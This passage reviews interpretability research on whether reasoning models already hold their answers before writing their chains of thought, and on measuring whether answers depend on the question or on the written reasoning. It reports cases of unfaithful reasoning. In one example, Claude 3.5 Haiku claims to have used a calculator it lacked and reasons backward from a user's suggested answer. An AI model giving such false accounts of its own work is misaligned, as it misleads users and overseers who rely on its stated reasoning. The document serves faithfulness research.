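Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, wanted a single probe that could predict, at any point in a response, which of four options DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, would give as its final answer. An ordinary linear probe was right 32 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent for guessing. An attention probe on the same layer was right 88 percent of the time.

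The linear probes that Cox and colleagues used had an easier job, because they always read the same token at the end of the prompt. In a long chain of thought, an arbitrary token may be a comma, a name or part of a side calculation, and its activation need not contain the answer. An attention probe deals with this by learning which tokens to look at. In its basic form, it has a learned vector $q$ that scores each activation $h_i$ up to the current position $t$, and a learned matrix $V$ that turns the weighted sum into scores for the options:

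$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j\le t} e^{q\cdot h_j}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(V\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i h_i\Big)$$

If only one of 100 tokens carries the answer, a plain average gives that token 1 percent of the weight. An attention probe gives it 92 percent if $q\cdot h_i$ is 7 for that token and 0 for the others. A confident prediction at step 50 may therefore come from a token at step 5. It shows that the answer was readable somewhere in the text so far, but not that the model still represents it at step 50.

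A probe this flexible might also work out the answer itself from information about the question in the activations. Boppana and colleagues trained a copy on random labels, and it did no better than chance. That doesn't rule this out, because random labels would have kept a probe from learning either to solve questions or to read answers. Better evidence is that the probe, trained on one set of questions, still predicted DeepSeek-R1's choices 68 percent of the time on a much harder set.

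### Easy recall and hard science

Those two sets were MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up collection of 5,280 questions in 57 subjects, many of which mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Besides DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues studied GPT-OSS 120B, a larger version of the OpenAI model in the steering experiments. They compared the attention probe with forced answering and with a monitor, two other ways of predicting the final choice from a partial chain of thought. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial text and gave the option the model was heading for, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet show it.

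On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative when the activations reveal the answer well before the text does. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two benchmarks differed much less for that model. Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from the monitor's prompt, which said to choose "N/A" when in doubt. But the prompt was the same on both benchmarks, so it can't explain the difference between them.

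When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in option B was already above 90 percent at the end of the prompt and stayed there. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or higher and never fell below that level.

Another question was about what a line of Python 3 code prints. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model discussed the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. The probe can therefore confidently predict an answer early on that the model later abandons. The model backtracked or reconsidered about twice as often per step in responses where the probe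 was not confident throughout as in those where it was. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such changes usually reflect real uncertainty. However, they found that neither the text nor the probe's prediction consistently changed first.

Once a probe can read the answer, the model could stop writing. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 percent confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, presumably for other thresholds. Saving half the tokens on the hard questions suggests that much of the text there also comes after the probe can read the answer, even if the answer wasn't available at the start.

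Boppana and colleagues also ran MMLU on four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Probes could read the answer early on more accurately in larger models, although the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters looked much alike. For the 1.5-billion model, probe accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the idea that a question's difficulty depends on the model, and that a small model has to work out what a large one can recall. The probes were less reliable on some of these models, and in the 14-billion model those for most layers failed altogether, possibly because of unstable training.

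### A lens reading at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, instead used the logit lens to follow the answer in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they decoded the activation and counted the model as committed to the answer if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their main score is the share of steps at which either the model was committed and the answer had appeared, or neither was true.

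The average was 61.9 percent. They sorted the disagreements into overlapping types, and 58 percent fell into one they call confabulated steps, where the model has supposedly settled on the answer but keeps writing as if it hadn't. In one example, a model was asked which of five runners was fastest. The right name, Evelyn, already had a probability of 0.97 after the first step, and the model then correctly calculated everyone's speed over ten more steps.

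The definition of a confabulated step is looser than the name suggests. A step counts if the lens and the text disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02, even if that probability is low. Steps can also count when the text has already stated the answer and the lens keeps missing it. The researchers estimate that 85 percent of confabulated steps come from responses in which the lens did not find the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. In Gemma 3 27B, whose output layer compresses the probabilities, all 5,880 disagreements counted as confabulated, although none of its responses showed such an early answer. When Li and colleagues examined 314 responses more closely, they found that the probability stayed above 0.3 throughout the confabulated steps and averaged 0.85. So the pattern they describe does occur, but the 58 percent figure probably overstates how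 common it is.

Some of the scores also seem more likely to reflect differences in how the models format their answers than in when they reach them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, every model scored either about 0.9 or below 0.26. Qwen 2.5 scored 0.90 with 7 billion parameters, 0.19 with 14 billion and 0.90 with 32 billion.

Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models, and the two methods agreed on about three quarters of them. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the lens didn't. The reverse happened at none of the steps in the middle layers and at 1.5 percent in the final ones. A positive lens reading is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a negative one is weak evidence that the answer is absent. Li and colleagues also fitted a tuned lens on 30 examples for each of four combinations of model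 and benchmark, and its results matched those of the logit lens at least 99.2 percent of the time.

In one of their examples, the lens missed an answer that was already in the text. Qwen 2.5 14B was looking for the smallest value of an expression and wrote an inequality proving that it can't go below 16. At the end of that step, the lens gave 16 a probability of zero. One step later, the model wrote that the minimum is 16, and the probability was 1. The lens may have missed it earlier because it mostly shows the next word to be written.

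To test whether the models use what the lens reads, Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction from the activations and let the model generate a new response. This switched 55 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B's answers between right and wrong on one benchmark, but none of another 32-billion-parameter model's answers on GPQA-Diamond. Each figure is based on 20 questions and uses the intervention strength that changed the answer's probability most. At high strengths, the model sometimes misspelled the answer, writing "wumpu" for the made-up word "wumpus", so a wrong answer doesn't always mean it had changed its conclusion.

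### Answers that form during the writing

The arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues give the clearest example of answers that aren't present at the start. All problems of one type have the same layout, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems to predict the variable's value, a single digit. No sum in the test problems, such as 2 + 3, appeared in the training problems, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums.

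In problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the best probe before the reasoning predicted A correctly in 18 to 26 percent of cases, depending on which of the nine models was tested. For five models the figure was exactly 17.8 percent, probably because the probe just predicted the most common digit. During the reasoning, accuracy reached at least 93 percent in every model. B takes only one addition, and the probes predicted it correctly before the reasoning in 29 to 67 percent of cases. The models therefore seem to do part of the first step while reading the question, and essentially none of the second. When a problem contained a sum that the answer didn't need, the probes predicted its result correctly at most 44 percent of the time, even during the reasoning.

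Kudo and colleagues then kept the written reasoning fixed, replaced blocks of activations with those from a different problem, and checked whether the model's answer changed to that of the other problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it did when they replaced activations in the last part of the reasoning, but hardly ever when they replaced activations in the question. The intermediate result B = 5 depended in the same way on the equation written just before it. In some other model families, activations in the question had a weak effect on this intermediate result.

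Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a single method, Tele-Lens, on 12 kinds of task. Tele-Lens resembles a tuned lens, with a small nonlinear network between the activation and the output matrix, but they trained it to predict the final answer instead of the next token. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning to see how far ahead a specialized model could plan.

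The Parity task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models solve it by going through the sequence and keeping count. After the second-to-last digit, the Tele-Lens gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the specialist. If either model had worked out the count while reading the question, the Tele-Lens should have been able to read the answer throughout the reasoning. Similarly, in a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer appeared only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

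On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the Tele-Lens could make some prediction of the answer within the first few tokens. But these early predictions were correct less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression of the answer. When a prediction's confidence was high enough, they made the model skip reasoning and answer immediately. This happened for 16 percent of the common-sense questions, 12 percent of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

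### The sentence that settles it

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the moment when the answer stops changing. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in the answer it gave after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \underset{1\le i\le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

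Every chain of thought has such a sentence by definition, even if confidence rises slowly, but the rise is usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition-style maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Before this jump, the model's confidence in one or more other answers was often fairly high and then fell, and the chains in which this happened were more than twice as long as the others. After the jump, the model often produced text questioning or rechecking its answer, but this almost never changed the result. Boppana and colleagues are more inclined to treat such moments as genuine, though they compared whole responses with one another and didn't test whether a given recheck made a difference.

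Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in the reasoning, using harder competition problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer 95 percent of the time. When they cut the text at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer 61 percent of the time. Part of this difference may come from where the answer is written down. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that when worked solutions end with an answer line, corruption tests largely measure the position of that line. If the boundary is often the sentence that first states the result, changes before the cut will sometimes alter the stated answer, while changes after the boundary leave it intact.

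The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the benchmark, and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, and contrast this with the result of Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues had discarded every response where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This filter removes most of the questions on which Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning. The comparison therefore covers only questions hard enough to need some reasoning, and it provides no evidence about answers held at the end of the prompt.

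A boundary at 13 percent also doesn't necessarily mean the model found its answer quickly. The figure is a share of the whole text, so a model that checks its work at length will have an early boundary even if it took many tokens to reach the answer.

### Difficulty, size and the choice of reader

Most of these results are consistent with each other if the timing of the answer depends on how many dependent steps the model needs, given what it already knows. A question about a historical term may take one act of recall, and its answer is readable at once. Parity and the two-step sums need results that build on each other, and their answers become readable as the model writes. Kudo and colleagues use this explanation to account for the difference between their findings and those of Cox and colleagues, whose probes, they point out, also struggled on logic puzzles.

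Model size helps with recall but doesn't seem to help much with multi-step computation. A probe could read the one-step result before the reasoning began in 50 percent of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B and 67 percent for the 32B model. For the two-step result, the share was 18 percent for both. A larger model should therefore have more of its answers ready before it reasons on a test like MMLU, but it may still have to write out a chain of simple sums.

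Different methods of reading a model's answer from its activations can give different results. On MMLU, the Tele-Lens was confident enough to skip the reasoning for 12 percent of questions, while the attention probe was at least 90 percent confident from start to finish on 41 percent. It's hard to say how much of this gap is due to model size. The probe was used on DeepSeek-R1, which is about twenty times the size of Qwen3-32B, the model used with the Tele-Lens, but the Tele-Lens also reads only one token at a time, and the two confidence thresholds aren't equivalent. Forced answering has a different weakness, which is that models are rarely made to answer suddenly in training. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 models, forced answers got worse in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's predictions did not.

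Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forcing a model to answer partway through its chain of thought with letting it continue from the same point. Given only the first 10 percent of the text, the model could often reach the right answer by continuing, but in 42 percent of those cases it failed when forced to answer immediately. They conclude that the answer was in the model's state and that forcing the model to answer failed to extract it. However, a model can keep reasoning as it continues, so some of those answers may not have existed yet when the text was cut.

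Researchers also differ on when an answer counts as settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the largest jump in confidence, whereas *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as settled only once no later forced answer is wrong, and places that point near the end of the reasoning.

These explanations do not easily account for two results. In ProsQA, one of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, the model must trace a path through a web of made-up categories. Accuracy was near zero without reasoning and above 94 percent with it, so the answers should have formed late. Yet the answer often showed up in the lens long before it appeared in the text, in one case from the first step of more than thirty. However, the task may have been easier than it looks. In its standard form, ProsQA offers two words to choose from, so guessing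 would be right half the time. An accuracy near zero suggests that the models failed to give a usable answer without reasoning, perhaps because of the format, and they may have been able to solve some of the problems immediately.

The other is the gap between Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B. The models are similar in size, and Scalena and colleagues ran them on the same benchmarks and read their answers the same way. Their training presumably made them behave differently, for example in how long they keep checking a result, but nobody has tested this yet.

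## Measuring whether the answer depends on the question or on the written reasoning

A model can hold information that never reaches its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Gemma 2 9B problems about nested brackets, which require keeping track of how many brackets are still open. Linear probes read this number from the model's activations with 82 percent accuracy, yet the model solved none of the problems when it wrote out its own reasoning. (A score of exactly zero suggests some trouble with the answer format. Even so, the information was there and didn't help.)

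Besides finding a readable answer, researchers need to know what the final answer depends on. Measuring how much it depends on particular tokens or internal features is called attribution. Here the main comparison is between the tokens of the question and the tokens of the reasoning. The answer should depend mostly on the question if the model already had it before reasoning, and mostly on the reasoning if the model works it out in writing.

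### Where the gradient falls

Once a model has written its reasoning and its answer, researchers can compute the answer loss, which is low when the model gives the answer tokens a high probability. The gradient of this loss at a given token shows how much a tiny change to that token would change the loss. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jinghan Jia, Joe Benton and Eric Easley take the length of the gradient at every token $t$:

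$$g_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_A}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the answer loss and $e_t$ is the embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. They then add up these lengths separately over the prompt $P$, the reasoning $C$ and the answer $A$. If the three sums are $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$, the two measures are shares of the total:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

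DE stands for direct effect and Nec for necessity. A high Grad-DE suggests that the model takes its answer directly from the question, and a high Grad-Nec suggests that it relies on its written reasoning.

As an invented example, suppose a prompt has three tokens with gradient lengths of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The reasoning has four, with lengths of 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5, and the answer has one, with a length of 0.4. The prompt's lengths add up to 1.2, the reasoning's to 2.4, and all the lengths together to 4.0. Dividing the first two sums by the total gives a Grad-DE of 0.3 and a Grad-Nec of 0.6. If adding a hint raised the prompt's sum to 2.4 and lowered the reasoning's to 1.2, the two values would swap.

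The shares for the question, the reasoning and the answer itself add up to 1. When the answer is short, one measure nearly determines the other, so their agreement is weak evidence. The sums also grow with the number of tokens. A thousand reasoning tokens with a gradient length of 0.01 each add up to 10, twice as much as a hundred question tokens with 0.05 each, even though each question token matters five times as much, so a model might raise its Grad-Nec just by writing more.

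Gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes. If the reasoning about Ralph's iPhone says that Apple released the phone in 2007, a tiny shift in the embedding of that date may hardly affect the answer, while replacing the date with 1907 could reverse it. Jia, Benton and Easley therefore call their measures diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

### Blocking attention to one part of the text

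A bigger intervention is to stop the answer from drawing on part of the text at all. Jia, Benton and Easley run the model normally, then block attention from the answer tokens to the prompt, and then, in another run, block attention from the answer tokens to the reasoning. They compare the resulting answer probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

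$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

Suppose a model normally gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. Blocking the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.8, while blocking the reasoning lowers it to 0.3. KL-DE is then about 0.04 and KL-Nec about 0.79, so blocking the reasoning changes the answer probabilities much more than blocking the prompt does.

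Even when the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt, the reasoning tokens still can, so their residual streams may hold information from the prompt that the words don't express, possibly including an early answer. The model could use that information when it answers, and KL-DE would count the effect as coming from the written reasoning.

To validate the measures, Jia, Benton and Easley compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, using only cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models, acting as judges, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases for Qwen and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek. Qwen also scored as more faithful on both gradient measures and on a measure of how uncertain another model is about the answer when it reads only the reasoning.

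KL-Nec ranked the models in the wrong order. Blocking the reasoning changed the answer probabilities less for Qwen, which more often admitted using the hint. The paper attributes this to a bias in the measure but doesn't identify its source. The bias may arise because the hint is still in the prompt when the reasoning is blocked. A model that writes "the professor says B, so I'll go with B" can also choose B without writing anything, so it would get a low KL-Nec even though its account is honest.

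This validation is weak because, with only two models, any measure that differs between them has an even chance of ranking them correctly, and the two gradient measures hardly count as separate successes. The measures are also checked against whether the model mentions the hint, which is little evidence of how it would have reached an answer without one.

KL-DE can change sharply when a model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after training. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.999, the divergence is close to 0 when blocking the prompt leaves the answer unchanged, but 6.9 when blocking it makes the model equally certain of a different answer. On a model trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell erratically with the model's certainty, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly. Because Grad-DE is a ratio, anything that shrinks all the gradients equally cancels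 out. Jia, Benton and Easley therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures when they train models.

### Moving activations from one run to another

Researchers can also use activation patching to test whether a particular activation affects the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the method as comparing a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, with a corrupted run, in which a changed input makes it fail. Researchers copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and check whether the model now answers correctly. Kudo and colleagues similarly swapped activations between arithmetic problems.

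To study reasoning, the clean run can be one where the model reasons, and the other run can be one where it has to answer immediately. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. At one layer, the researchers replace the activation at the last prompt token with the activation from a single reasoning token, then let the model continue. Repeating this for every layer and reasoning token shows where the text carries enough information to recover the answer. The answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so the model is unlikely to recover one by luck.

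Such a recovery can have causes other than the content of the reasoning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) patched activations from a model's reasoning into its direct answers to 32 maths problems. The output moved toward what the model produced with reasoning even when the activations came from a different, randomly chosen problem, though it moved less than with activations from the same problem. Some of the effect is therefore probably a general shift toward how the model behaves when it reasons.

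### Features that direct and reasoned answers share

Copying a whole activation moves everything in it at once. To work with smaller pieces, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation $r$ as a combination of features from a long list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,r + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $a$ is the strength of one feature, and $\hat r$ is the reconstruction. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, but $\sigma$ sets most entries of $a$ to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for a single recognisable concept.

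In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used such features for patching on GSM8K problems, copying a small set of them from runs with reasoning into runs without it. This made the answer more probable in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, turned the experiment around and took features away. They recorded the activation at the answer position twice, once when the model answered directly and once after it had reasoned, and ran both through the same sparse autoencoder. Then they removed the features active in both from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer $\hat y$ fell:

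$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r'), \qquad r' = r - W_{\text{dec}}\,(a \odot m)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for a shared feature and 0 for any other, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 without the shared features, $\Delta p$ is 0.7. Wang and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of faithfulness, because the direct answer needs concepts that are also present after the reasoning.

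They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Averaged over layers, $\Delta p$ ranged across models from 0.37 to 0.92 on ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 on GSM8K. The amount of overlap hardly predicted the effect of removing it. When the two activations were more similar than usual, an above-average effect was only 8 percent more likely than otherwise expected.

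As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run. They describe the effect as close to zero, which is accurate for some models but not all. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, the effect was 0.20, about half that of removing the shared features. Removing the strongest features of the direct run, whether or not they were shared, had about the same effect as removing the shared ones.

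$\Delta p$ also may not measure faithfulness. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions where the direct and reasoned answers agreed, and compared activations at the point where the model states the answer, so the shared features could largely represent the answer itself. To check this, they gave the model each option letter by itself, noted which features became active, and found that sparing those features made almost no difference. But a model may represent "the answer is B" differently from the letter B by itself.

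The contrast between the tasks adds to this doubt. The highest scores are on easy science questions, which a model is also most likely to be able to answer before it reasons. If the model recalled the same answer both times and the reasoning contributed nothing, we would expect a high $\Delta p$. The low scores on GSM8K may partly reflect low confidence, since an answer's probability can't fall by more than its starting value.

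### More influence on harder tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu also corrupted the text, but had the model continue from the corrupted step. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model write the rest. The changes included altering a number, swapping plus for minus, and confidently asserting a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

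| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the written reasoning has more influence on tasks that the model finds harder. Part of this pattern could have come from using different kinds of change on different tasks, because Jia and Mu at first altered numbers only on GSM8K. They therefore tested the missing combinations of task and change on Gemma. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K and 64.5 percent on the harder task, multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Misleading statements did so in 6.5 percent and 18.6 percent of cases, respectively.

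Even within MMLU, where every question has the same format, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5 percent on high-school psychology to 53.7 percent on global facts.

In a statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of change for 0.8 percent. These figures overstate the effect of difficulty, because each of the four difficulty levels was a particular group of tasks, and the 98.8 percent covers everything that differs between those groups. On multistep arithmetic, the kind of change still made a difference of 46 points. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences between models either. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard are almost equally accurate, but their error rates are 12.4 and 40.9 percent.

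Automatic scoring overstated how often continuations on BIG-Bench Hard followed the changed step to a wrong answer. The share was 44 percent according to the automatic labels, but 24 percent when two people checked a random sample. That was still higher than the 15 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K.

The DeepSeek model rarely ended up with a wrong answer, even on tasks where its accuracy was low. Jia and Mu suggest that training for long reasoning taught it to check its work. But they changed steps only in the text it writes after its long reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the context, the model may have taken the answer from there.

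Difficulty also can't explain everything that Ye and colleagues found with a related test. They corrupted a step, cut the text after it and compared the model's confidence with its confidence after the full, correct reasoning. They define confidence, $\text{LD}$, as the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival, scaled so that different models are comparable:

$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

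A value of 50 means the corruption halved the gap. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories, the average was 84 for Llama 3.1 8B but −52.5 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma was more confident of the right answer when its reasoning contained an error. It solved 99 percent of the puzzles, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning on them is a post-hoc rationalisation.

A model that ignores a wrong step may already have had the answer, or it may have redone the step correctly without saying so. On GSM8K, Gemma reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5 percent of continuations, and the text alone doesn't show which happened. Jia and Mu say their test measures how the text influences the answer, not whether the text reflects the model's computation.

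### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Anthropic researchers study how a model produces a step of its reasoning by tracing the features that lead to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method.

The method relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the component's calculation. Here the component is each layer's MLP, which transforms each vector separately. The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers and added error terms to correct its mistakes on a given prompt. They copied the attention patterns from the real model and held them fixed. They could then calculate how strongly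 each feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and draw the strongest contributions as an attribution graph.

One of the prompts needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model working out that the square root of 64 is 8, a step the model described in its reasoning. Another prompt needed the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

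In a third prompt, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this number came from the suggested 4 and from the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. It had divided 4 by 5 to find an intermediate result that would lead to the user's answer. (The cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so the product is nearer 3.8.)

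An attribution graph describes the stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by suppressing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When they varied the user's suggested answer to the cosine problem, the reasoning reached whatever answer the user proposed. When they did the same with the square-root problem, the model always got 8, though with some second-guessing.

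These are among the clearest demonstrations of how a misleading step arises, but they are single examples. Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts where they already suspected what they would find, and say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also couldn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because they held the attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

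### When the model writes down an early answer

The cosine problem also shows how attribution can mislead. Before the model writes its final 4, it has already written that the cosine is 0.8 and that the next step is to multiply by 5. The final answer could depend almost entirely on those words. Most of the gradient might fall on the reasoning, and blocking attention to the prompt might change nothing. If someone replaced 0.8 with 0.6, the model would probably answer 3. Each result would be evidence that the model relied on its reasoning, which it did, even though the user's 4 had already determined what that reasoning would say.

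The same can happen without a hint. Suppose a model recognises the anachronism in the sentence about Ralph by the time it reaches the colon, and begins its reasoning with "This sentence contains an anachronism". It can later copy its "yes" from that line. The early answer then affects the final answer through the line, but a measure that starts from the finished text detects only the line's effect on the final answer. Gradients, for example, are computed with the words of the reasoning held fixed, so they leave out whatever led the model to choose those words.

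To detect the missing link, researchers have to change something before the reasoning and let the model write the reasoning again. Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer, and the indirect effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured also captures a hint's influence through the text. When there is no hint to vary, researchers could instead replace the activation at the colon with one from a question that has the opposite answer, make no further changes, and see whether the model writes reasoning for that opposite answer. The steering experiments came close to this, but the steering continued while the model wrote.

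## What a readable answer does and does not prove

Suppose a probe at the colon correctly predicts that a model will answer "yes" to the question about Ralph's iPhone. This doesn't prove that the model had already detected the anachronism, though that is the natural explanation. The probe may instead have learned to solve such questions itself, or to react to a word that usually goes with "yes". Later in the text, a probe may simply detect the word the model is about to write. Researchers have controls for each of these possibilities, but even passing them all wouldn't establish that an early answer makes the reasoning unfaithful.

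### What a probe can learn on its own

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2 percent right, and a small nonlinear network got 97.3 percent. Hewitt and Liang also added a control task to measure how much the probes could achieve by memorising. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only word by word.

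On the control task, the linear probe got 71.2 percent right and the network got 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the real score minus the control score selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe. The paper's own method scored 74 percent on such labels, although other tests had suggested it was unusually selective. Activations normally contain the identity of the word, which gives a probe much of what it needs to predict a random label.

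In studies of early answers, probes are usually tested on new questions, so memorising the training questions wouldn't help. Shuffling the labels is still useful, because it shows what a probe scores when there is nothing to find. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from the reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the correct answer. A probe could do well just by learning that late activations usually work, so they also shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves anything that position alone predicts. They report that the outcome was readable on all 25 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B and on all but one for Qwen 2.5 7B.

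As with the attention probe on DeepSeek-R1, shuffled labels can't rule out that a probe works out the answer itself. Researchers usually keep the probe linear or very small so that it can't compute much. They can also check the questions the model gets wrong, where a probe that reads the model's answer should give the model's wrong answer and a probe that solves the question itself should give the correct one.

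### A giveaway in the question

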